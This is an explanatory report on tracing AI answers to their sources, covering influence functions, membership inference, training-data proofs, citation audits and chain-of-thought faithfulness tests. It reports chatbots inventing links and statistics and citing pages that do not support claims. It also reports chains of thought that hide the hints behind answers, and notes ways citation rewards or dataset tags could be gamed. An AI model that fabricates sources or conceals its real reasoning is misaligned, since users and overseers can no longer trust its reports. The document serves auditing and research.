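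In a model with only two parameters, p and q, the gradient might be (2, 1) for the answer, (1, 0) for training text A and (0, 1) for training text B. Without the Hessian, we multiply the matching entries and add them up, which gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the average loss curves four times as sharply along p as along q, the inverse Hessian divides the p entry by four, so A's score falls to 0.5 while B's remains 1. B is now more influential because the other training data largely fixes p, so removing A would hardly change it.

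For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, which is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods. GradSim omits the Hessian, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for the model's layers. All three used compressed gradients. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the parameters could lower the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections for stopping early alter what the score estimates.

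Researchers can test the estimates by retraining small models, and one common test is the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using 100 training runs that each used half of the training text. For each run, the researchers add up the influence scores of the texts in the run's half to predict the loss on a given passage. They check whether ordering the runs by predicted loss gives the same order as the actual losses.

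The prediction assumes that the effects of separate texts add up, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains. This assumption can fail when texts duplicate each other. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the model forget it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss such groups. The paper validates its scores using 270 small models trained with different groups of sentences removed, but cautions that the scores may still not predict the size of a removal's effect.

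Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training texts one would expect to matter. They trained a second model without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact. For each test case that only the full model got right, they then looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the relevant feature. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, whereas BM25 reached 100%.

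Influence functions did poorly on facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In a closer analysis of the model trained on Wikipedia, using K-FAC, only 19% mentioned both and 66% mentioned just one.

The scores may be inaccurate, or the model may have learned facts partly from sentences that don't state them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Removing the sentences about the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough training evidence by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The model could evidently give many correct answers without those sentences, although the filters may have missed some of them. These models were small, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

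Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared an influence method, TrackStar, with a text-matching method, BM25, on a larger model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million training passages. BM25 found a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of about 5,400 facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. So TrackStar was worse at finding passages that state a fact but better at finding passages that change the model's answer. However, an extra step at the end of training is not the same as removing a passage from the start, which was impractical to test at this scale.

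In one of their cases, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The passage with the highest influence score was about someone else, Alemayehu Mariam, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model doesn't know about the person and guesses from associations between names and nationalities. A text search would rank a passage reporting Shumye's death in Addis Ababa near the top. That passage would support the answer, but it would not be the reason the model gave it if the model was guessing.

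Sometimes the influence score is misleading. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the highest-scoring passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues think the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so the passages that taught it this had very small gradients by the end. For the answer that Cadillac began in Detroit, the highest-scoring passage advertised a podcast about games and comics, which they regard as noise. Larger models relied more on passages that state the fact, so the gap between influence and text matching may be smaller for current models.

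### Training a model to name its datasets

Text matching and influence functions both look for individual texts after training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, instead train the model to name the dataset behind a response. They give each dataset a tag and use every training example in two versions. In the ordinary version, the model learns to answer the question. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. The training combines the two:

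total loss = loss on the ordinary version + β × loss on the tagged version

The number β sets how much weight the tags receive. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

Mo and colleagues tried this on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B. They trained both further on five datasets, including medical questions, questions about invented authors and multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. On new questions, both models gave the correct tag about 96% of the time. A separate model with 1 billion parameters, trained to sort responses by dataset, did slightly better, at 98% to 99%.

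The small classifier's success suggests that the five datasets are easy to tell apart, so a correct tag may show only that the model recognised the topic. Mo and colleagues disagree because DebugLM kept its accuracy when they restricted answers to a single letter, while the text-matching methods failed. But DebugLM could still have recognised the topic from the question. DebugLM did outperform the classifier and the text-matching methods on a harder task, in which each of 199 invented authors had a separate tag. Even then, a tag counted as correct if it named the source of the test question, which doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently without that source.

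The tags also cover only the five added datasets. Llama and Qwen had already been trained on much larger collections, and DebugLM has no tags for that data. A developer has to add the tags during training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information look better sourced.

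### Testing whether a document was in the data

Outside auditors usually can't search the training data or change the training. Membership inference tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training set. As *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains, models often give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The simplest test calculates the average loss over the document's n tokens:

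average loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

A low loss suggests that the document was in the training data, but some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard software licence will have a low loss whether or not the developer used that particular copy, so the auditor needs something to compare the loss with. Some tests compare the document with slightly altered versions of itself, and others use only its least probable tokens.

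*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more thorough method that uses shadow models. The auditor trains several imitations of the target model, some with the document and some without it, and checks which group the target resembles. This takes a lot of compute if the target is large.

Membership inference often fails on large language models. These models train on huge collections and see most documents only a few times, so a single document has little effect on the parameters. Documents inside and outside the training set also overlap. If fifty websites carry the same news report, the model may predict the fiftieth copy well even though the developer left that copy out of the training data.

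*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that one of the strongest tests can succeed on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but has limited effectiveness when the model sees each text only once, as is common in practice. Results also vary with the subject of the text and the size of the model. Some published successes need particular caution. For example, one benchmark used older Wikipedia articles as training documents and newer ones as the comparison, so a test could do well by recognising recent events.

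Testing a whole dataset is easier than testing a single document, because the auditor can combine many weak signals. Suppose being in the training set lowers a document's loss by only 0.05 standard deviations. Nobody could detect that in one document. With 10,000 documents from the dataset and 10,000 similar documents that the developer didn't use, the difference between the two averages would be about 3.5 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the auditor must be sure the two groups are otherwise alike.

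### Proving what went into training

This kind of comparison can help confirm that a developer used a dataset it has disclosed, but it is much harder to confirm that the developer disclosed everything. Shen and colleagues point out that an auditor can test for a missing dataset only if she already knows what to look for. Finding one undisclosed book in the training data would show that the developer's list is incomplete. Even many negative results wouldn't rule out omissions, because the tests miss many documents that were in the training data and the auditor may have tested for the wrong ones.

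A developer could provide better evidence by keeping a record of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a model. It builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier idea that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using to check that a developer used only data from a public trust. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the parameters at intervals during training and lists the data used in each interval. The verifier starts from one saved copy, trains on the listed data and checks whether the result is close enough to the next copy.

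Repeating every interval of training could in principle show that the list of training data is complete. If each interval used only the listed data, and together the intervals lead from the starting parameters to the finished model, no other data could have affected it. But this means repeating the whole training run, and a verifier who repeats only some intervals may miss one that used undisclosed data. The developer could also train on undisclosed data first and present the result as the starting point.

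Choi and colleagues offer a way to prevent this. Training programs derive their random choices, including the starting parameters, from a number called a seed. If the developer commits to a seed in advance, the verifier can recreate the starting parameters and check that they match the developer's. Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model predicts a text better just after training on it. A verifier with copies of the model saved during training can look for this effect before it fades, whereas ordinary membership inference uses only the finished model. In their experiments, these checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

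Such a check need not make the data public. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the verifier receives only hashes, short codes calculated from the data and the saved parameters. The verifier's program then runs on a computer cluster that has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world. This would partly answer the trade-secret objection that xAI has raised in court, because the verifier could confirm the developer's statements without seeing the data.

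Proofs of this kind still face practical obstacles. The same paper says that developers need better tools for replicating training runs, especially where a model learns from the scores of another trained model, as chatbots often do when trained on human feedback. A proof also requires records saved during training, so developers can't produce one for an older model if they didn't keep them. Neither the EU template nor California's law requires such records. Shen and colleagues nevertheless see technical verification as an alternative to making developers disclose more of their data.

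### Tracing and truth

A trace can lead to a document that is wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of an OLMo answer stating that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can often follow a link to the original web page to judge its reliability, which the tool doesn't assess. OLMoTrace ranks documents higher when they share more vocabulary with the answer. If the April Fool's article about microscopic bees were in the training data, it would probably rank high for an answer that repeated the story. If many websites had copied the article, the user might see ten documents that all appeared to confirm the story.

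A missing match is also not a sign of error. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had the open model Pythia continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They picked out 4,701 runs of six tokens in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 90%. They found no match in the training data for 59% of these runs, although such high probabilities might suggest copying. The share without a match was 33% for texts about drugs and 75% for nuclear physics. Some of the missing matches may be an artefact, because the search index split text into tokens differently from the model.

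Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't check whether the unmatched text was true. A statement can easily be correct without appearing in the training data. The film trilogy in the earlier example lasts 558 minutes. If nobody had ever published that total, an answer giving it would have no match, even if the data included each film's running time.

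## Citations to sources found by search

When a chatbot searches the web, it can link to the pages it found, and readers can open them without any access to the model or its training data. These citations can go wrong in four ways:

- **The page does not exist.** The site has removed it, or the model made up the address.
- **The page is off topic.** It exists, but it is about something else.
- **The page does not support the claim.** It covers the topic but does not state or imply the claim.
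- **The page did not influence the answer.** It supports the claim, but the model got the claim from somewhere else.

A reader can open the link to check whether the page exists, covers the topic and supports the claim, but finding out whether the page influenced the answer takes an experiment.

### How a citation gets attached

A model can cite sources as it writes by adding a citation mark to each sentence. If the mark is a number that a program later turns into a link from the search results, the model can pick the wrong number but can't invent a page. If the model writes the web address itself, it can produce a plausible one that never existed.

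A program can also add citations after the model has finished, by searching for a page that matches each statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparison of the two approaches that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

Some interfaces return the exact passage they cite. In one that Anthropic introduced for software developers in 2025, each reference gives the passage's character position in the source document. A reader can compare the statement with a few lines instead of a long page, but still has to judge whether those lines support it.

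Citing is harder for deep research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Several copies of a model, or several different models, often share the work, and a claim may pass through two or three summaries before it reaches the reader. Developers can train these agents to cite well. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent with a score that weighted the report's content at 0.5, citation quality at 0.2, format at 0.2 and sufficient use of search at 0.1.

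### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually count good citations in two ways:

citation recall = statements that their citations support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a chatbot describes Illingworth and Jack's article on poetry workshops in five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? |
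|---|---|---|
| The article appeared in 2018 | Journal page, university page | Both do |
| One of the groups was in Manchester | Journal page | Yes |
| The other group was in Bristol | Journal page | Yes |
| The article proved that poetry boosts memory by 27% | Journal page, dead link | Neither does |
| The researchers interpreted five of the poems | None | |

Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. The statement about the five poems is true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. If the chatbot deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% and the answer would still contain the false figure of 27%. High precision alone is therefore weak evidence that a reader can check most of an answer.

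The definitions vary in practice, so figures with the same name may not be comparable. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to identify sentences that don't need a citation, and leaves them out. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses the same two terms for a different comparison, between the papers a model cites and those a human author cited on the same subject.

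### Links to pages that do not exist

Inventing web addresses was an obvious fault of early chatbots with search. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight of them on articles from 20 news publishers. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and that licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citation. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. Later that year the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC audited news answers, and developers have since replaced most of the models in both audits.

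In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separated invented web addresses from pages that had disappeared. Their program requested each cited page and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A dead page counted as stale if it had a saved copy and as invented if it didn't. They set aside pages that refused the program access, because nearly all of those open normally in a browser.

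They applied this to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of invented links, and Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest.

Whether a system's dead links are stale or invented gives a clue to how it cites. All the dead links from four OpenAI models with search were invented, which would fit a model that writes addresses itself instead of copying them from search results. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as one would expect if it retrieved real pages through an out-of-date index. Rao and colleagues could not confirm either explanation without access to the systems.

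They also report that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than ordinary models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two such agents, and Google's produced almost three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. The difference therefore reflects Google's product more than deep research in general.

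On a larger set of expert questions from 32 fields, about 8% of the 168,021 links were dead. The share was 5.4% for business and 11.4% for theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its worst result in healthcare, where 17.4% of its links were dead.

Rao and colleagues' claim that their figures for invented links are a lower bound is doubtful, because the Wayback Machine has not saved every page. If it missed a real page that the owner later deleted, a link to that page would count as invented.

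The marketing-software company Ahrefs found lower rates when it checked 16 million addresses cited by six AI assistants, according to beSpacific's *New Study*. ChatGPT did worst, with 2.38% of its cited addresses returning the standard "not found" error, against a baseline of 0.84%. Ahrefs counted only that error, while Rao and colleagues also counted other errors and failed connections.

Dead links are fairly easy to correct. Rao and colleagues published urlhealth, an 83-line program that checks whether an address works and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. They let three models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions and replace any links that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another breakdown in the same paper, 1.8% of links from GPT-5.1 and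 0.5% from Gemini were likely invented even after the correction, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the remaining rates are low by either measure.

The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or just blocked. The method also needs a capable model. The small model GPT-5 nano called the program but often failed to use the result, and repeated the same invented addresses through as many as 14 rounds of correction. And since urlhealth doesn't check the page's content, a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live but useless one.

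### Working links that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured how often a working link supports the claim. In May 2026 they published results for 14 models on 130 research questions from two public test sets. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program then split the report into sentences, paired each one with its citations, downloaded the cited pages and ran three checks:

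1. **Link works.** The program can open the page. Paywalls and blocked access count as failures.
2. **On topic.** A language model compares the sentence with the first 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether both are about the same subject.
3. **Supported.** A language model checks the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence against the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the model is unsure.

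| Model | Questions answered with citations | Link works | On topic | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
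| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim they were cited for. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually see what looks like a suitable source. The three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a report with citations.

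Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points lower than Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one request to an outside program, such as a web search. The figures are the shares of citations that supported the claim:

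| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The shares of working and relevant links stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload: they still find suitable pages but confuse what each one says. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Some samples also look small. Claude's results at ten calls, with 92.3% of links working and 74.4% supporting the claim, would result from 36 and 29 of 39 citations.

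The method may also make the results look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence that has none. If a citation is meant only for the last of three sentences, the program still tests all three against the page. The topic check uses only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly two printed pages. If the support check used the same shortened text, it would have missed evidence further down a long page.

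The study included a manual check of only 50 to 100 of the judging model's decisions on support, and it doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with the model. The gap between relevance and support is probably real, because it appears in all 14 models, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Chaganti's experiment helps explain why more searching might not lead to better support. He had a small model (4 billion parameters) write cited summaries on 63 research topics. When he increased the extract it saw from each source from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58%. Most of the gain came from the first 400 additional characters. When he replaced the search results with papers a human expert had cited, support again reached 58%. Longer extracts therefore improved support, whether or not the source was the best one to cite.

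Longer extracts did not help the model find the right sources. The search retrieved fewer than half of the papers that human experts had cited, so the model could not cite the rest. Chaganti also tried repairing the citations after writing, by deleting weak claims or moving their citations to other sources. This raised support but made the model cite fewer of the right papers. Chaganti used a second checking program to confirm that longer extracts improve support. The result may not hold for much larger models, which can already read whole pages.

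### Tests of consumer chatbots

An ordinary user asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer with a few links, which is a simpler task than a research report. In August 2026, the American policy research group Just Facts published a test of the paid versions of four chatbots on 100 multiple-choice questions about politics, as Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports. The models were ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Just Facts also asked for the web addresses of their sources and received 419:

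| Result | Sources |
|---|---|
| Exists and supports the answer | 192 (46%) |
| Page does not exist | 104 (25%) |
| Does not answer the question | 77 (18%) |
| Unrelated to the issue | 18 (4%) |
| States the opposite of the answer | 15 (4%) |
| Is false, in the judgement of Just Facts | 13 (3%) |

The share of good sources was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok. Just Facts found no trace of 86 of the missing pages in the Wayback Machine or on Google, which suggests that the chatbots invented about a fifth of all the sources.

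This is well above the rates that Rao and colleagues found for older models. The set-up may be responsible, because Just Facts gave each chatbot all the questions together in a spreadsheet, and a chatbot that must list sources for 100 answers at once may not search for each of them. Gemini could not read the spreadsheet, and it invented questions and answered them before reporting the problem.

Just Facts also wrote the questions, many of them from its own website, decided the correct answers and judged the sources. But it fixed its method in advance and published all the data, so others can check the judgements. Its last category mixes support with truth, because a false page can still support the answer. Even if all 13 false pages supported their answers, the share of supporting sources would rise only to 49%.

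Even a citation that supports its claim can be a poor choice. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI published results from testing the same four chatbot brands on more than 3,100 news questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. Forum AI also said that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. If so, readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by how well sourced it looks. However, Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data in response.

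A chatbot's access to a website can affect whether it cites that site. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and the two Gemini models in 4% to 7%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models almost never did. Stanford HAI attributes the difference mainly to rules on scraping and licensing.

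A chatbot's answer can change if it finds a different source from the one the question was based on. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One chatbot instead found an English-language industry website that gave a range of 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. A citation to that website would support the chatbot's answer, even though the answer disagrees with the BBC article.

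### Errors that arise between agents

These audits count bad citations but don't show where in the system they arose. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced the origin of bad citations in three deep research systems with public code: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, several agents, which are language models with separate tasks, pass text to one another. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The details vary between systems; MS-Agent, for instance, has an additional agent that writes the chapters.

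For each sentence that an agent writes, the method compares the sentence with the text that the agent received:

1. A language model collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a **hallucination**.
2. The model discards the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent **relied on uncited input**.
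3. The model looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the sentence is **uncited output**.
4. The model keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites. If these don't support it, the sentence has **insufficient citations**.

The method traces a fault in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the report. If that agent made no mistake, the method checks the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues backward until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

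Agents were most reliable when they worked with one document at a time. In AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single pages had a fault. The share was much higher for sampled sentences in summaries of several search results (62%) and in the researcher's notes (71%). The orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sentences, but it was responsible for 85% of the faults in the final reports.

One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the final report. Another is that the method works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

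Recall for the final reports was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit, but the systems had different kinds of faults. About 31% of AI-Q's faults were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages the notes were based on, so a developer could fix some of its faults without improving the model.

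In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the faults were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them, much as Claude did with the 27%. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model for all its agents, while the other two systems use stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, but they did not run one system with different models to test this.

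They then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Additional instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

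Neither change noticeably affected the reports' quality score. Recall rose by 5 percentage points, but its standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for much of the gain. The tracing method is also imperfect, and its labels matched human labels for 76% of the 50 sentences that people classified.

AI-Q's original precision of 88% is higher than the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found in their check on support, which also tests individual citations. AI-Q may cite better than the models in their study, but the two studies also measured citations differently. Hirsch and colleagues compared each claim with the page text saved in the system's own log and discarded links the system had never retrieved. Onweller and colleagues downloaded the pages again later, when some had changed or were inaccessible. A developer that keeps such logs can therefore measure its citations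 more accurately than an outside auditor.

### Sources that did not influence the answer

All these measurements compare a claim with the text of its source, so they can't show whether the model used the source. To test that, researchers remove or alter the source, run the model again and compare the answers. This kind of testing goes back to a 2024 paper by Wallat and colleagues.

Suppose the chatbot gives 10% as the figure for merchant mariners and cites the industry website. A researcher asks the same question 20 times with the website's text in the input and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same. The repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the chatbot answers 10% in 19 of the runs with the website and in 2 of the runs without it, the website had a strong influence. If the numbers are 19 and 18, the chatbot would usually have given that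 answer without the website.

The second result may occur because the model learned the figure in training or because another page in its input contains the same figure. The researcher can test which by removing every page that gives the figure. If the answer still doesn't change, the figure probably came from training.

Altering the source is often more informative than removing it, though it can prove influence more easily than rule it out. The researcher could change the website's range to 14–16%. A chatbot that now answers 14% must have taken the figure from that page. But if it still answers 10%, it might still have relied on the original page, because it may have rejected the new figure for conflicting with other pages or with what it learned in training.

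Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman film instead altered a passage the model had not cited. It showed that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. The experiment could not show whether the passage the model originally cited had influenced the answer, because that passage was still in the input.

Users of commercial chatbots can't run these tests because they don't control what the model reads, but developers could run them from their logs. None of the 2026 audits of commercial products described above included such a test.

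The 86 apparently invented sources in the Just Facts test were unfaithful as well as useless, because a page that never existed can't have influenced an answer. The four chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly (82%), but only 46% of their sources held up, so many correct answers must have come from the models' training or from pages they didn't cite. Just Facts suspects that its own website was among those uncited pages. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned the group in the reasoning they displayed while answering, and Grok and Claude cited it for only a few answers.

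The logs of a deep research system provide better evidence, because they contain everything that each agent received. Hirsch and colleagues label a sentence as relying on uncited input when only an uncited passage in the agent's input fully supports it. Any citation on that sentence probably doesn't identify where the claim came from. Checking the logs takes less computation than running the model again, but the evidence is still indirect. Although a matching passage in the input is a likely source, the model could have produced the sentence without it.

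Current training may not discourage unfaithful citations. Zhu and colleagues used a reward that depends on the quality of the citations for each claim, not on whether the cited source influenced the claim. An agent could earn this reward by writing a claim from what it learned in training and then finding a page that supports it.

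## The reasoning a system shows

Removing a source can show that a page influenced an answer, but not what the model did with it. For that, readers usually turn to the reasoning a product displays, which can take several forms. Suppose a chatbot has given the false figure of 27% for Illingworth and Jack's article, and the user wants to know where it came from. The examples in this table are invented:

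| Form | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | The model writes it before the answer and uses it as input for the rest | "I can't open the article. Similar studies report gains of 20% to 30%, so I'll say 27%." |
| Displayed summary | A program, such as a second model, condenses the chain of thought | "Reviewing the article's findings on poetry and memory." |
| Later explanation | The model writes it after the answer, when the user asks about the figure | "The figure comes from the results section." |

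Here only the full chain of thought reveals the guess. The summary leaves it out, and the later explanation is false.

When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model writes a new response and may have to do so without its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the system discards the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini after each turn of a conversation and keeps only the messages. These models then have to reconstruct an explanation from the visible conversation.

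### What the providers display

Anthropic never gives developers who build on Claude the model's full chain of thought. Its documentation page *Thinking* describes two main settings. One returns a summary written by a different model. The other returns no reasoning text and is the default for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and most other recent models, so an application built on these models has no reasoning to show unless its developer requests the summary. Opus 5.5 may refuse if a user asks it to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer.

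Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and that the summary keeps the key ideas. Users can't check whether it does, because no setting returns the original.

OpenAI's guide likewise says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, for safety reasons. The company's open model gpt-oss is an exception, since anyone who runs it can read the full chain of thought. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, also from OpenAI, says that the models OpenAI hosts won't offer this for the time being. Google's Gemini models also provide only summaries, according to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on research at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group.

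### The hint test

The most common test of whether a chain of thought is faithful has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

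Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. In the other 150, the model typically gives arguments about the subject, as if they had determined its answer. The 800 questions without a switch don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

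Some of the 200 switches to the hinted option may be due to chance, since models don't always answer the same way twice. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If the model switched to each of those two 10 times, about 10 of the 200 switches were probably due to chance too. Removing them gives a corrected score of 50 ÷ 190, or 26%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a test of this kind, with a correction for chance, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Several researchers repeated the test on newer models in 2026.

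*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model itself had previously chosen that option 35.5% of the time.

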